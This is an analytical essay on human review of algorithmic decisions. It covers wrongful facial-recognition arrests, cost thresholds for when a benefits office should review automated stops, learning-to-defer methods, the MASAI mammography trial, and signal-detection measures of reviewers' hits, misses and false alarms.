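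These rulings leave open what counts as corroboration. In Detroit, police put a photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up after a facial recognition search, and a carjacking victim picked her out. Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent ten hours in jail before police admitted their mistake. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). The victim's identification was not an independent check on the search. If a program finds the person in a database who most resembles the culprit, an honest witness may well choose that person too. The ACLU (2024) told the court that an identification based solely on a facial recognition result is inherently suggestive. Detroit police no longer make arrests on the basis of such line-ups.

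A better rule would require at least one fact that connects the suspect to the crime and does not depend on the suspect's face, such as a payment record or a phone's location. Without such a fact, officers would not make an arrest. The rule would also require officers to tell the magistrate about the match, the quality of the picture, any other candidates and any evidence against the match. On the facts alleged, this rule would have prevented the arrests of Osorio, Dillon and Lipps. It would also have prevented Woodruff's, unless police had other evidence against her. In Reno, the rule would have helped only if officers had known about it.

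### Whether "context matters" settles anything

One objection is that people can defend almost any design by appealing to context. A police chief can say that a case was urgent, and a minister can say that there are too many claims for individual review. Crootof and colleagues themselves warn that generalities about context are at best little more than platitudes, and admit the irony of making that point in general terms.

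Most of the nine features are more useful than that, because an outsider can check them. For example, police had time to call Osorio's employer, since they arrested him more than four months after the incident at the bank. They arrested Dillon nine months after the incident at the restaurant.

Sometimes the features of a setting clearly favor one design. A bank's fraud filter has to act within seconds, the bank can reverse a block, and a wrongly blocked customer will soon complain. Designers who disagree about much else would probably agree to let the filter block the card and have a clerk correct mistakes afterwards.

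The benefits office is harder, because both possible defaults harm someone. Let p be the probability that a recommendation to stop a payment is right. Let W be the harm of stopping a payment wrongly, and M the harm of wrongly continuing one, in each case until someone reads the file. Stopping by default causes less harm on average if

(1 − p)W < pM, which is the same as W/M < p/(1 − p).

The office's algorithm is right in 80% of cases, so the limit is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a wrong stop is more than four times as harmful as a wrong payment, the payment should continue until someone has reviewed the file. A wrong stop probably is that harmful, because a claimant who cannot pay rent may lose their home, while the office can often recover an overpayment from later payments. If 95% of the algorithm's recommendations were right, the limit would rise to 19, and the office would have to reconsider its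 default.

The features do not determine W and M. Somebody has to decide how many overpayments are as bad as one missed rent payment, and reasonable people could give very different answers. The office should record who made that judgement and what they decided, because a general reference to context would hide it. The formula also leaves out dignity. Someone who believes a defendant is entitled to a human decision will not accept an automatic sentence, however close p comes to 1.

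## Choosing which decisions a person sees

Each month, the benefits office receives 500 recommendations to stop a claimant's benefits, but it has time to review only 300 carefully. It could try to read every file anyway, pick the files most likely to be wrong, draw a random sample, or wait for claimants to complain.

### What each method misses

If caseworkers review all 500 stops, they will see every wrong one. But they have only the time meant for 300, so they will miss errors that take a while to find. Tiredness makes this worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Reviewing "everything" also tends to cover only one kind of decision. Caseworkers who read every recommended stop never see the 9,500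 claims that the algorithm lets through.

With a threshold, caseworkers review only the files above a set level of risk or uncertainty. Risk and uncertainty thresholds can select different files. The algorithm may give a very high confidence score to stopping a payment when the family would lose its home, and a very low one to stopping a payment worth $10 a month. An uncertainty threshold misses errors made with high confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the data fit more than one answer, from novel cases, where the training data included few or no similar cases. A novel case can still receive a high confidence score, for instance when an employer starts paying wages in a way that appears in none of the past records.

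If caseworkers review a random sample of 300 stops, they leave two fifths of the wrong ones unread and spend most of their time on decisions that were right. But the sample shows how often the algorithm is wrong, even where nobody suspected a problem. A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a caseworker read 100 of the 9,500 claims that went through and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 285 claims.

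When complaints trigger review, claimants help choose which decisions a person sees, and they often know things that are not in the file. But some never learn of the decision, do not understand it or find an appeal too daunting. In Michigan, the unemployment agency eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud penalties that claimants had not appealed. Complaints also tend to come after payments have stopped, and people who are overpaid rarely complain.

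### When a review is worth its cost

A review can do good or harm. Let p be the chance that the algorithm's output is wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and L the loss she avoids each time. On average, a review then saves p·h·L. But she may also reverse an output that was right. If she does this to a share f of the right outputs, at a loss of M each time, the average harm is (1 − p)·f·M. With c as the cost of the review, it is worth doing when

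p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c, which is the same as p > (c + f·M)/(h·L + f·M).

Suppose the caseworkers correct 60% of wrong stops and reverse 5% of right ones, so h = 0.6 and f = 0.05. Either mistake costs $1,000 and a review costs $20. The threshold is then 70/650, or about 0.11.

Suppose also that p is 0.35 for 200 of the 500 stops and 0.10 for the other 300, so 70 stops in the first group and 30 in the second are wrong. Each review in the first group gains $210 from corrections, loses $32.50 from mistaken reversals and costs $20, for a net gain of $157.50. Each review in the second group has a net loss of $5 by the same calculation. The office should therefore review the 200 stops in the first group and use its remaining 100 places for random checks.

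If the office draws those checks from the other 300 stops, the checks lose about $500 a month in total, a modest price for finding out whether p is 0.10 in that group. If p were 0.25, each review there would gain $92.50, and the office would be leaving 75 wrong stops uncorrected among files it considered fairly safe. It could also use some of the 100 places to review the 9,500 claims that nobody otherwise reads.

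The table compares the four methods under two assumptions. The first is that hurried caseworkers correct fewer errors in proportion to the time they lose, which lowers h to 0.36. The second is that half of the wrongly stopped claimants and a tenth of the others complain.

| Files the caseworkers read | Number of files | Wrong stops corrected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All the stops, in a hurry | 500 | 36 |
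| A random sample of the stops | 300 | 36 |
| The 200 above the threshold and 100 of the rest at random | 300 | 48 |
| Only the stops that claimants contest | 90 | 30 |

Reviewing files after a complaint is the most efficient method here, with one correction for every three files, but caseworkers never see half of the wrong stops. The office could review the contested files first and use the threshold to fill most of the remaining review places.

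The result depends heavily on the reviewer. A careless caseworker who approves nearly everything might correct 10% of the wrong stops and reverse only 0.5% of the right ones. The threshold rises to 25/105, or about 0.24. Giving her the 200 riskier files is still worthwhile, but each review gains only $11.75, and she corrects 7 of the 70 wrong stops. The office would gain far more by improving her reviews than by selecting her files better.

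The threshold depends just as much on L, the harm done by a wrong stop. If L is $3,000, the threshold falls to about 0.04 and all 500 files are worth reviewing. The rule also assumes that a stop takes effect if nobody reads the file. If payments continue by default instead, the main purpose of a review is to find the stops that are right, and the office has to redo the calculation.

If the purpose is dignity, p no longer matters in choosing which cases a person reviews. Someone whose payment is rightly stopped has as much claim to a hearing as someone whose payment is wrongly stopped, so all 500 cases need a review by a person, and the office is 200 reviews short. Ranking the files doesn't solve this. The office can hire more caseworkers, or it can stop only as many payments each month as it can hold hearings for and let the others continue. It could also shorten the hearings, but hearings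 that are too short become a formality.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

An office can also program the system to leave certain cases to a person. The oldest rule for doing this goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. The program estimates a probability for each possible answer and declines to answer if the highest one is too low. If the loss from declining is a fraction λ of the loss from an error, the program should decline whenever the highest probability is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, it answers only when that probability is at least 90%, because below that level the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining.

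Chow's rule assumes that declining a case costs the same no matter who gets it next. The review rule gives the same result as Chow's rule when the reviewer never makes a mistake (h = 1 and f = 0). It then becomes p > c/L. In the benefits office, c/L is 0.02, so all 500 stops would qualify for review. If the office used Chow's rule with its actual caseworkers, it would send them 300 files on which their reviews lose money.

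Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, a method that takes the person's mistakes into account. During training, the program incurs a loss for its own error if it decides a case and for the person's error if it passes the case on, so it can learn when passing a case on would make things worse. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

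Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. Likewise, if the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should pass on fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

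Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert costs nothing. The program should defer a case x when

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

Here Y is the right answer and M is the expert's answer. The left side is the probability that the program's best answer, y, is right, and the right side is the probability that the expert's answer is right. The program can therefore defer even when its answer has a 95% chance of being right, if the expert's has a 98% chance.

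For a yes-or-no decision such as stopping a payment, this is the review rule with L = M and c = 0. The algorithm is right with probability 1 − p. The reviewer is right when she corrects a wrong output or leaves a right one alone, which has probability p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f). She is at least as likely to be right as the algorithm when p·h ≥ (1 − p)·f. For the careful caseworkers, this is true when p is at least about 0.08.

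Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the program and the deferral rule together. If the expert is very good with one group of cases, a simple program can ignore that group and concentrate on the others. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train the two separately. They object that a jointly trained system depends on the expert being available. If she is ill, the program has to decide the cases it handles worst. This seems a strong objection for most offices, where staff are sometimes away.

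### Confidence scores and data on reviewers

Deferral rules require calibrated confidence, meaning that when the program reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer, which worked better on a set of remote-sensing images.

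In the benefits office example, a small error in the estimate of p can change which files the office should review. The 300 safer stops have an estimated p of 0.10, just below the threshold of 0.11. If the true figure is 0.15, each review would gain $27.50 and the office should be reading those files. The estimate can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. If p is 0.30 for claimants with irregular wages and 0.05 for everyone else, an office using a single estimate of 0.10 would skip the files that most need a review.

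A large language model's confidence is even harder to judge. One common measure is to generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure but warns that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

To predict when a caseworker will be right, learning to defer also requires her past decisions and the correct answers for those cases. Alves and colleagues point out that the established methods for teams require every reviewer's decision on every training case. With nine reviewers and 1,000 files, that is 9,000 decisions, most of them made only for training. Their own method needs only one reviewer's decision per file. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also reduces the number of decisions needed, by asking only some of the experts about each training case. *No Need for Learning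 to Defer?* (2025) avoids the training step by using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of answers likely to contain the right one.

Data on reviewers also go out of date. Dang, Montreuil and Mever (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that clinicians are available only during their shifts and may become less accurate as they tire. Their method keeps learning while the system is in use and allows the pool of experts to change.

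### Several reviewers and too little time

If one caseworker is better than the algorithm and all her colleagues, a simple deferral rule sends her every case. Alves and colleagues therefore limit each reviewer's caseload and assign cases to minimize the total cost of errors, weighting missed fraud and false alarms differently. In tests on financial fraud, their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine fraud analysts in these tests were synthetic, because large datasets with decisions by several real reviewers are rare and expensive to produce.

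*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best assignment gives each case to the reviewer or program with the highest expected accuracy on it, after subtracting a penalty for using their time. This penalty, called a "shadow price", rises as that time becomes scarcer. With one program and one caseworker, the caseworker gets the cases where she is expected to improve most on the program's accuracy. These may not be the cases the program is least sure about, since some of those are hard for her too.

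A manager can also use the shadow price in a budget request to show what more staff would be worth. In the version of the example where a wrong stop does $3,000 of harm, all 500 files deserve a review. The caseworkers should read the 200 riskier files, which gain $577.50 each, and then 100 of the others, which gain $115 each. One more review would go to another of the safer files, so it would be worth $115 more than its $20 cost.

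Saketos and colleagues set a threshold for sending cases to an expert that depends on the backlog as well as on the program's accuracy, because each case sent lengthens the queue. Once the queue is full, the program has to decide every new case itself. The model includes the cost of waiting, but an office should still be careful about using such a rule. A claimant whose file arrives in a busy week would be less likely to get a review than someone with an identical file a week later, which is hard to justify to him.

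They also show why an office needs to check some of the cases it would otherwise leave alone. When the program decides a case itself, nobody finds out whether it was right. A few lucky results can therefore make the program look more accurate than it is, so that it defers fewer cases and nobody discovers the mistake. To prevent this, their method uses a cautious estimate of the program's accuracy until experts have checked enough cases. Unlike random checks, it directs reviews to the cases where the estimate is still uncertain. It also assumes that the program's accuracy never changes. In a benefits office the rules and the claimants do change, so the random checks should continue.

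Some research assumes that experts always give the right answer, which avoids the problem that learning to defer was meant to solve. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each further case. In one of their examples, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%. Their method accounts for workload, so late in the day it gives the program some difficult cases that it would have sent to the reviewer in the morning. It was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but this was shown only with simulated reviewers who tired in the way the researchers had assumed. Real caseworkers might follow a different pattern, such as recovering after a break.

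### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real reviewers on how to select cases comes from breast screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to standard double reading or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

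The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scans that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the scan without them, and to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which of the two groups to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

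| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The false alarm rate was almost the same. Sorting the scans probably does not explain the higher detection, since it gave most scans one fewer reader. The marks and visible scores are a more likely reason, though radiologists with less to read may also have been more alert. The trial introduced all the changes together, so these effects cannot be separated.

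The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include tumours that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it.

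ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the same result as a 12% reduction. That goes too far, because the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. Screening with AI found 81% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 74% for double reading, and this difference was statistically significant.

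Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which suggests that many of the extra findings mattered. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

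The trial supports reducing second readings, but it did not test leaving scans unread, because at least one radiologist read every scan. In the benefits office, 200 stops have no reader. MASAI also had a safe default, which sent the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse to standard double reading.

A missed cancer is usually discovered later, and the Swedish researchers could find it in the cancer registry. There is no such registry for wrongly stopped benefits, and a claimant may borrow from a relative and never contact the office again. The office would have to look for such errors itself, by telephoning a random sample of the claimants whose benefits were stopped without anyone reading the decision.

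## What happens when a person reviews an output

A caseworker who opens the right file can still miss an error in it. She can also see a problem where there is none and restore a payment the office was right to stop. If the office only counts how often she agrees with the algorithm, it cannot tell how often she makes either mistake.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well someone can distinguish the cases that matter from others that look similar. In review, the signal is a wrong output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and overriding a correct output is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the hit rate as the number of hits divided by the number of cases that contain a signal.

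Suppose the benefits office found time to review all 500 recommended stops carefully, and its caseworkers again corrected 60% of the wrong stops and reversed 5% of the right ones.

| | 100 wrong stops | 400 right stops |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers override | 60 hits | 20 false alarms |
| Caseworkers accept | 40 misses | 380 correct acceptances |

The hit rate H is 0.60 and the false alarm rate F is 0.05. Both depend on the caseworkers' sensitivity, meaning how different wrong and right stops look to them, and on their threshold, meaning how much evidence of a problem they need before they intervene. The usual model assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones. In this model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves,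 measured in standard deviations. The formulas for sensitivity and for the threshold (c) are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, the caseworkers have a d′ of about 1.90 and a c of about 0.70. If d′ were 0, they could not tell wrong stops from right ones. A positive c means they lean towards accepting.

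The careless caseworker from the earlier example corrected 10% of the wrong stops and reversed 0.5% of the right ones. Her d′ is 1.29 and her c is 1.93, so she is worse than her colleagues at telling wrong stops from right ones and also needs more evidence before she reverses a stop. If her manager persuaded her to be as critical as they are, so that she reversed 5% of the right stops as they do, her hit rate would rise to about 36%. To reach 60% without reversing more of the right stops, she would have to get better at recognising errors, which might take training or better records. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check other systems' recommendations, warns that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an overseer that has become better at recognising errors from one that has become more suspicious.

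### Why rare errors get through

Suppose a new version of the algorithm makes only 5 wrong stops in 500. If the caseworkers keep the same hit and false alarm rates, they will correct 3 wrong stops and reverse about 25 right ones. The office would then be right about 473 times, compared with 495 if it had followed the algorithm alone.

The caseworkers can avoid this by demanding stronger evidence. As in the review rule, p is the chance that a stop is wrong, L the harm of a wrong stop and M the harm of reversing a right one. The caseworkers do the least harm on average if they override only when the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely for a wrong stop as for a right one, where

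β = [(1 − p)/p] × (M/L).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, β is 4 when 20% of the stops are wrong and 99 when 1% are. At 99, caseworkers with a d′ of 1.90 would catch only about 7% of the wrong stops. An auditor who counted their misses might accuse them of rubber-stamping, although they would be making as few mistakes overall as they could.

If a wrong stop does ten times as much harm as a wrong payment, β falls to about 10. The caseworkers should then catch about 40% of the wrong stops and accept reversing about 1.5% of the right ones. If an office never tells its caseworkers how bad each mistake is, they have to guess where the threshold should be.

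People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

A reviewer should give some weight to the output itself. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), someone working with an alarm system does best by using a stricter threshold when the system has not raised an alarm than when it has. A reviewer can therefore agree with a good algorithm more often than the file alone would justify without showing automation bias, as long as they don't defer more than the algorithm's record warrants.

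*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. People make omission errors when they fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors when they follow the system without considering contradictory information. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on mixed decision systems, describes automation bias as particularly strong when people check decisions about other people for fairness.

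### What has to happen before a reviewer objects

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. They say it succeeds only if the information that would reveal a problem is available, and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly.

Suppose the algorithm has counted a one-off payment as monthly income, and a letter from the employer explains the payment. If the letter is in another department's system, the caseworker cannot use it. If it is on page 14 of a scanned file and she has five minutes, she may not notice it. If she reads it but does not know how the rules treat one-off payments, she may still approve stopping the benefit.

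All three failures count as misses in the office's statistics, but each needs a different remedy: connecting the two systems, putting the letter next to the income figure, or teaching the rule. Gaube and colleagues add that a reviewer's interpretation also depends on the consequences she expects from errors and interventions. A caseworker whose manager complains about every restored payment may fully understand the letter and still decide that it is not enough to restore the payment.

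### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

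People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 when people chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

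It is a little harsh to compare the combination with whichever does better alone, the person or the algorithm. An office may not know in advance which is better, and the higher of two measured results may be higher partly by luck. The experiments also measured performance on the task, not what a claimant gains from a hearing or an explanation. But an office that only wants fewer errors should compare its reviewed decisions with the algorithm's decisions alone, as well as with the decisions caseworkers made before they had an algorithm.

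Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall therefore persists with newer AI, but the confidence intervals from the two analyses overlap too much to show that it has grown.

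AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and acknowledge that the agents may have missed or misread studies. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models it covers are probably older than the ones organisations now use.

### Guessing whether a defendant will return to court

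Green and Chen's first experiment, from June 2018, shows in more detail how people lose some of an algorithm's accuracy. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants released before trial and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate.

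Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. A 30% prediction for a defendant who did neither earned 0.91.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
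| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The algorithm improved participants' performance, but only by about three fifths as much as copying it would have. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. Reviewers who cannot judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's have little basis for deciding which to trust when they disagree with it.

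Participants also used the algorithm differently for Black and White defendants. When its estimate was higher than people's usual guess, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for White defendants. They went above the algorithm's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about White defendants. Double counting may partly explain this. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account, and the Black defendants had more of them on average.

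*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) describes the evidence from such online experiments as mixed, and cites one in which race did not influence people's judgements. *Better Together?* (2025) found in a field experiment in child protection that making an algorithm's risk score available reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. Whether review adds or removes bias seems to depend on the people and the task, so an office has to measure the effect.

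Green later used evidence of this kind to question laws that rely on human oversight. But the participants were not judges, and race and gender were the only information they had about a defendant that the algorithm lacked. The experiment is a good test of whether people can improve on an algorithm by reviewing the same data, but it is much weaker evidence about a judge who hears the defendant speak.

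### Small corrections to large errors

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested the effect of letting people adjust a recommendation. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model or from earlier human participants. The researchers had picked human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

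The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendation unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments, but the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less.

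An organisation could easily misread such a result in its own staff. More of them would use the algorithm and feel sure of their decisions, but they would barely correct the worst mistakes.

The students may have lacked the information to catch these errors, rather than being lazy or trusting the model too much. A model that works from a profile makes its largest errors for people whose results do not fit their profile, such as a pupil with poor grades who is excellent at maths. The students saw only the profile too, so they probably had no way of recognising such cases. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the information was not available, so better attention would not have helped.

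### Changing how people review

The second experiment in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, run in March 2019, compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's estimate. In it, 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each person judged 40 cases.

In both settings, it worked best to have people make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, then let them change their answer. This gives the reviewer a reason to read the file before seeing the algorithm's answer. It seems to add little time when a judgement takes seconds. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used the same procedure in one of several conditions, with 50 defendants per participant, and the average durations it lists range only from 19.9 to 23.3 minutes. Judging first would add much more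 time in a benefits office, where the reviewer would have to decide each claim from scratch. It also did not solve the other problems. In every condition, participants failed to rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate, and they still treated Black and White defendants differently.

A forced pause is a weaker version of the same idea because it delays the output without requiring an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a wait as one of three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Taken together, the three reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. Because this result covers all three methods, it does not show that a pause works by itself. A caseworker who has to wait thirty seconds may spend them on something other than reading the file.

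Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, however, people with generative AI improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its output. This comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Green and Chen had hoped that listing the factors behind an estimate would prevent double counting. Their participants predicted better with explanations than without any algorithm, but not as well as those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Explanations take time to read, and they could make a reviewer more or less suspicious without helping her see errors. To find out whether they help, an office would have to compare hit rates and false alarm rates with and without them.

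Showing the AI's confidence also had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, and Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on confidence scores inconsistent. They describe a more promising approach, based on conformal prediction, in which the system produces a list of likely answers. If the list has one entry, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the list were more accurate, but they cannot give the right answer when the list omits it. For a decision with two options, such as stopping or continuing a payment, the list contains either one option or both, so it can only help the office decide which files need a person.

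Green and Chen also told some participants the true outcome after every prediction. This was the only version in which predictions were not reliably better than those made without an algorithm. One reason may be that single outcomes are misleading. If a defendant with a 20% risk of rearrest is arrested again, the estimate looks bad even if it was sensible.

None of these comparisons varied the time per case. In Green and Chen's first experiment, half of the participants finished within 12 minutes, including a tutorial and two surveys, so they spent less than half a minute on each defendant. More time might well have helped, but probably not equally on every file. Suppose extra minutes would raise the share of wrong stops a caseworker catches from 60% to 70%, and each wrong stop costs $1,000. The extra minutes are worth $35 on a file where the stop has a 35% chance of being wrong, but only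 $1 where the chance is 1%.

### Planting test errors

An office can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting files with known errors among the real ones. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Without such tests, an office rarely learns about its misses, because a wrong decision that a caseworker has approved looks like any other approved decision.

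Suppose 15 of the 300 files that caseworkers review each month are tests. At $20 a review, the tests cost $300 a month in staff time, and 15 real files go unreviewed. If the caseworkers find 9 of the 15 errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be from 32% to 84%. After a year at the same rate, the range would narrow to roughly 53% to 67%. The office would need much more data to compare individual caseworkers, and it should be slow to discipline anyone over a bad month.

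Planted errors can also change how people review. If only 1% of the real stops are wrong, 15 planted errors raise the share of wrong stops that caseworkers see to about 6%. Caseworkers who adjusted their threshold for reversing a stop to match would catch about 31% of the errors instead of 7%, but they would also reverse about two correct stops a month instead of almost none. This is worthwhile if a wrong stop does much more harm than a wrong payment, but not if the two are equally harmful.

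The tests have to resemble real mistakes, which is difficult because the office can only plant errors it already knows about. A caseworker might catch every planted error in income figures and still miss a kind of error nobody has thought of. The office also has to remove the test files before they affect a real claimant.

### Three months of checking a study assistant

Most of this evidence comes from people who did an unfamiliar task once. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues instead followed eight tutors at a German university for a three-month lecture period. The tutors taught statistics and oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week they read records of the students' chats and commented on at least five, explaining how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings,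 held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The work was manageable, but the tutors found it repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- **Filter:** tutors could choose chats by criteria such as length.
- **Saving:** they could put a chat aside for later.
- **Comments on their work:** they received feedback on the comments they had written.
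- **Sharing:** they could show interesting chats to other tutors.
- **Messages:** they could write to a student to clear up a mistake.
- **A changed assistant:** the researchers used the tutors' earlier comments to revise its instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. All but one felt more competent afterwards, and the other's rating did not change. But sharing chats seems to have made some of them notice how little contact they had with the students, and for all but one, ratings of how connected the work was to other people stayed the same or fell. They also still doubted that their comments mattered, which was reasonable because the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once.

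Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors. Eight people using the new version for about three weeks would not have been enough to tell, and the tutors had no agreed definition of an error. One noticed that he had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Until somebody decides how much help the assistant should give, nobody can count the errors tutors catch or miss. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can show tutors where they disagree, but that the teaching staff or someone else in charge has to set the standard.

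### What the reviewer knows that the system does not

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, the combination of an AI and a human reviewer outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One of the studies they cite gave people the same kind of help with different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

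| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for disagreeing with it.

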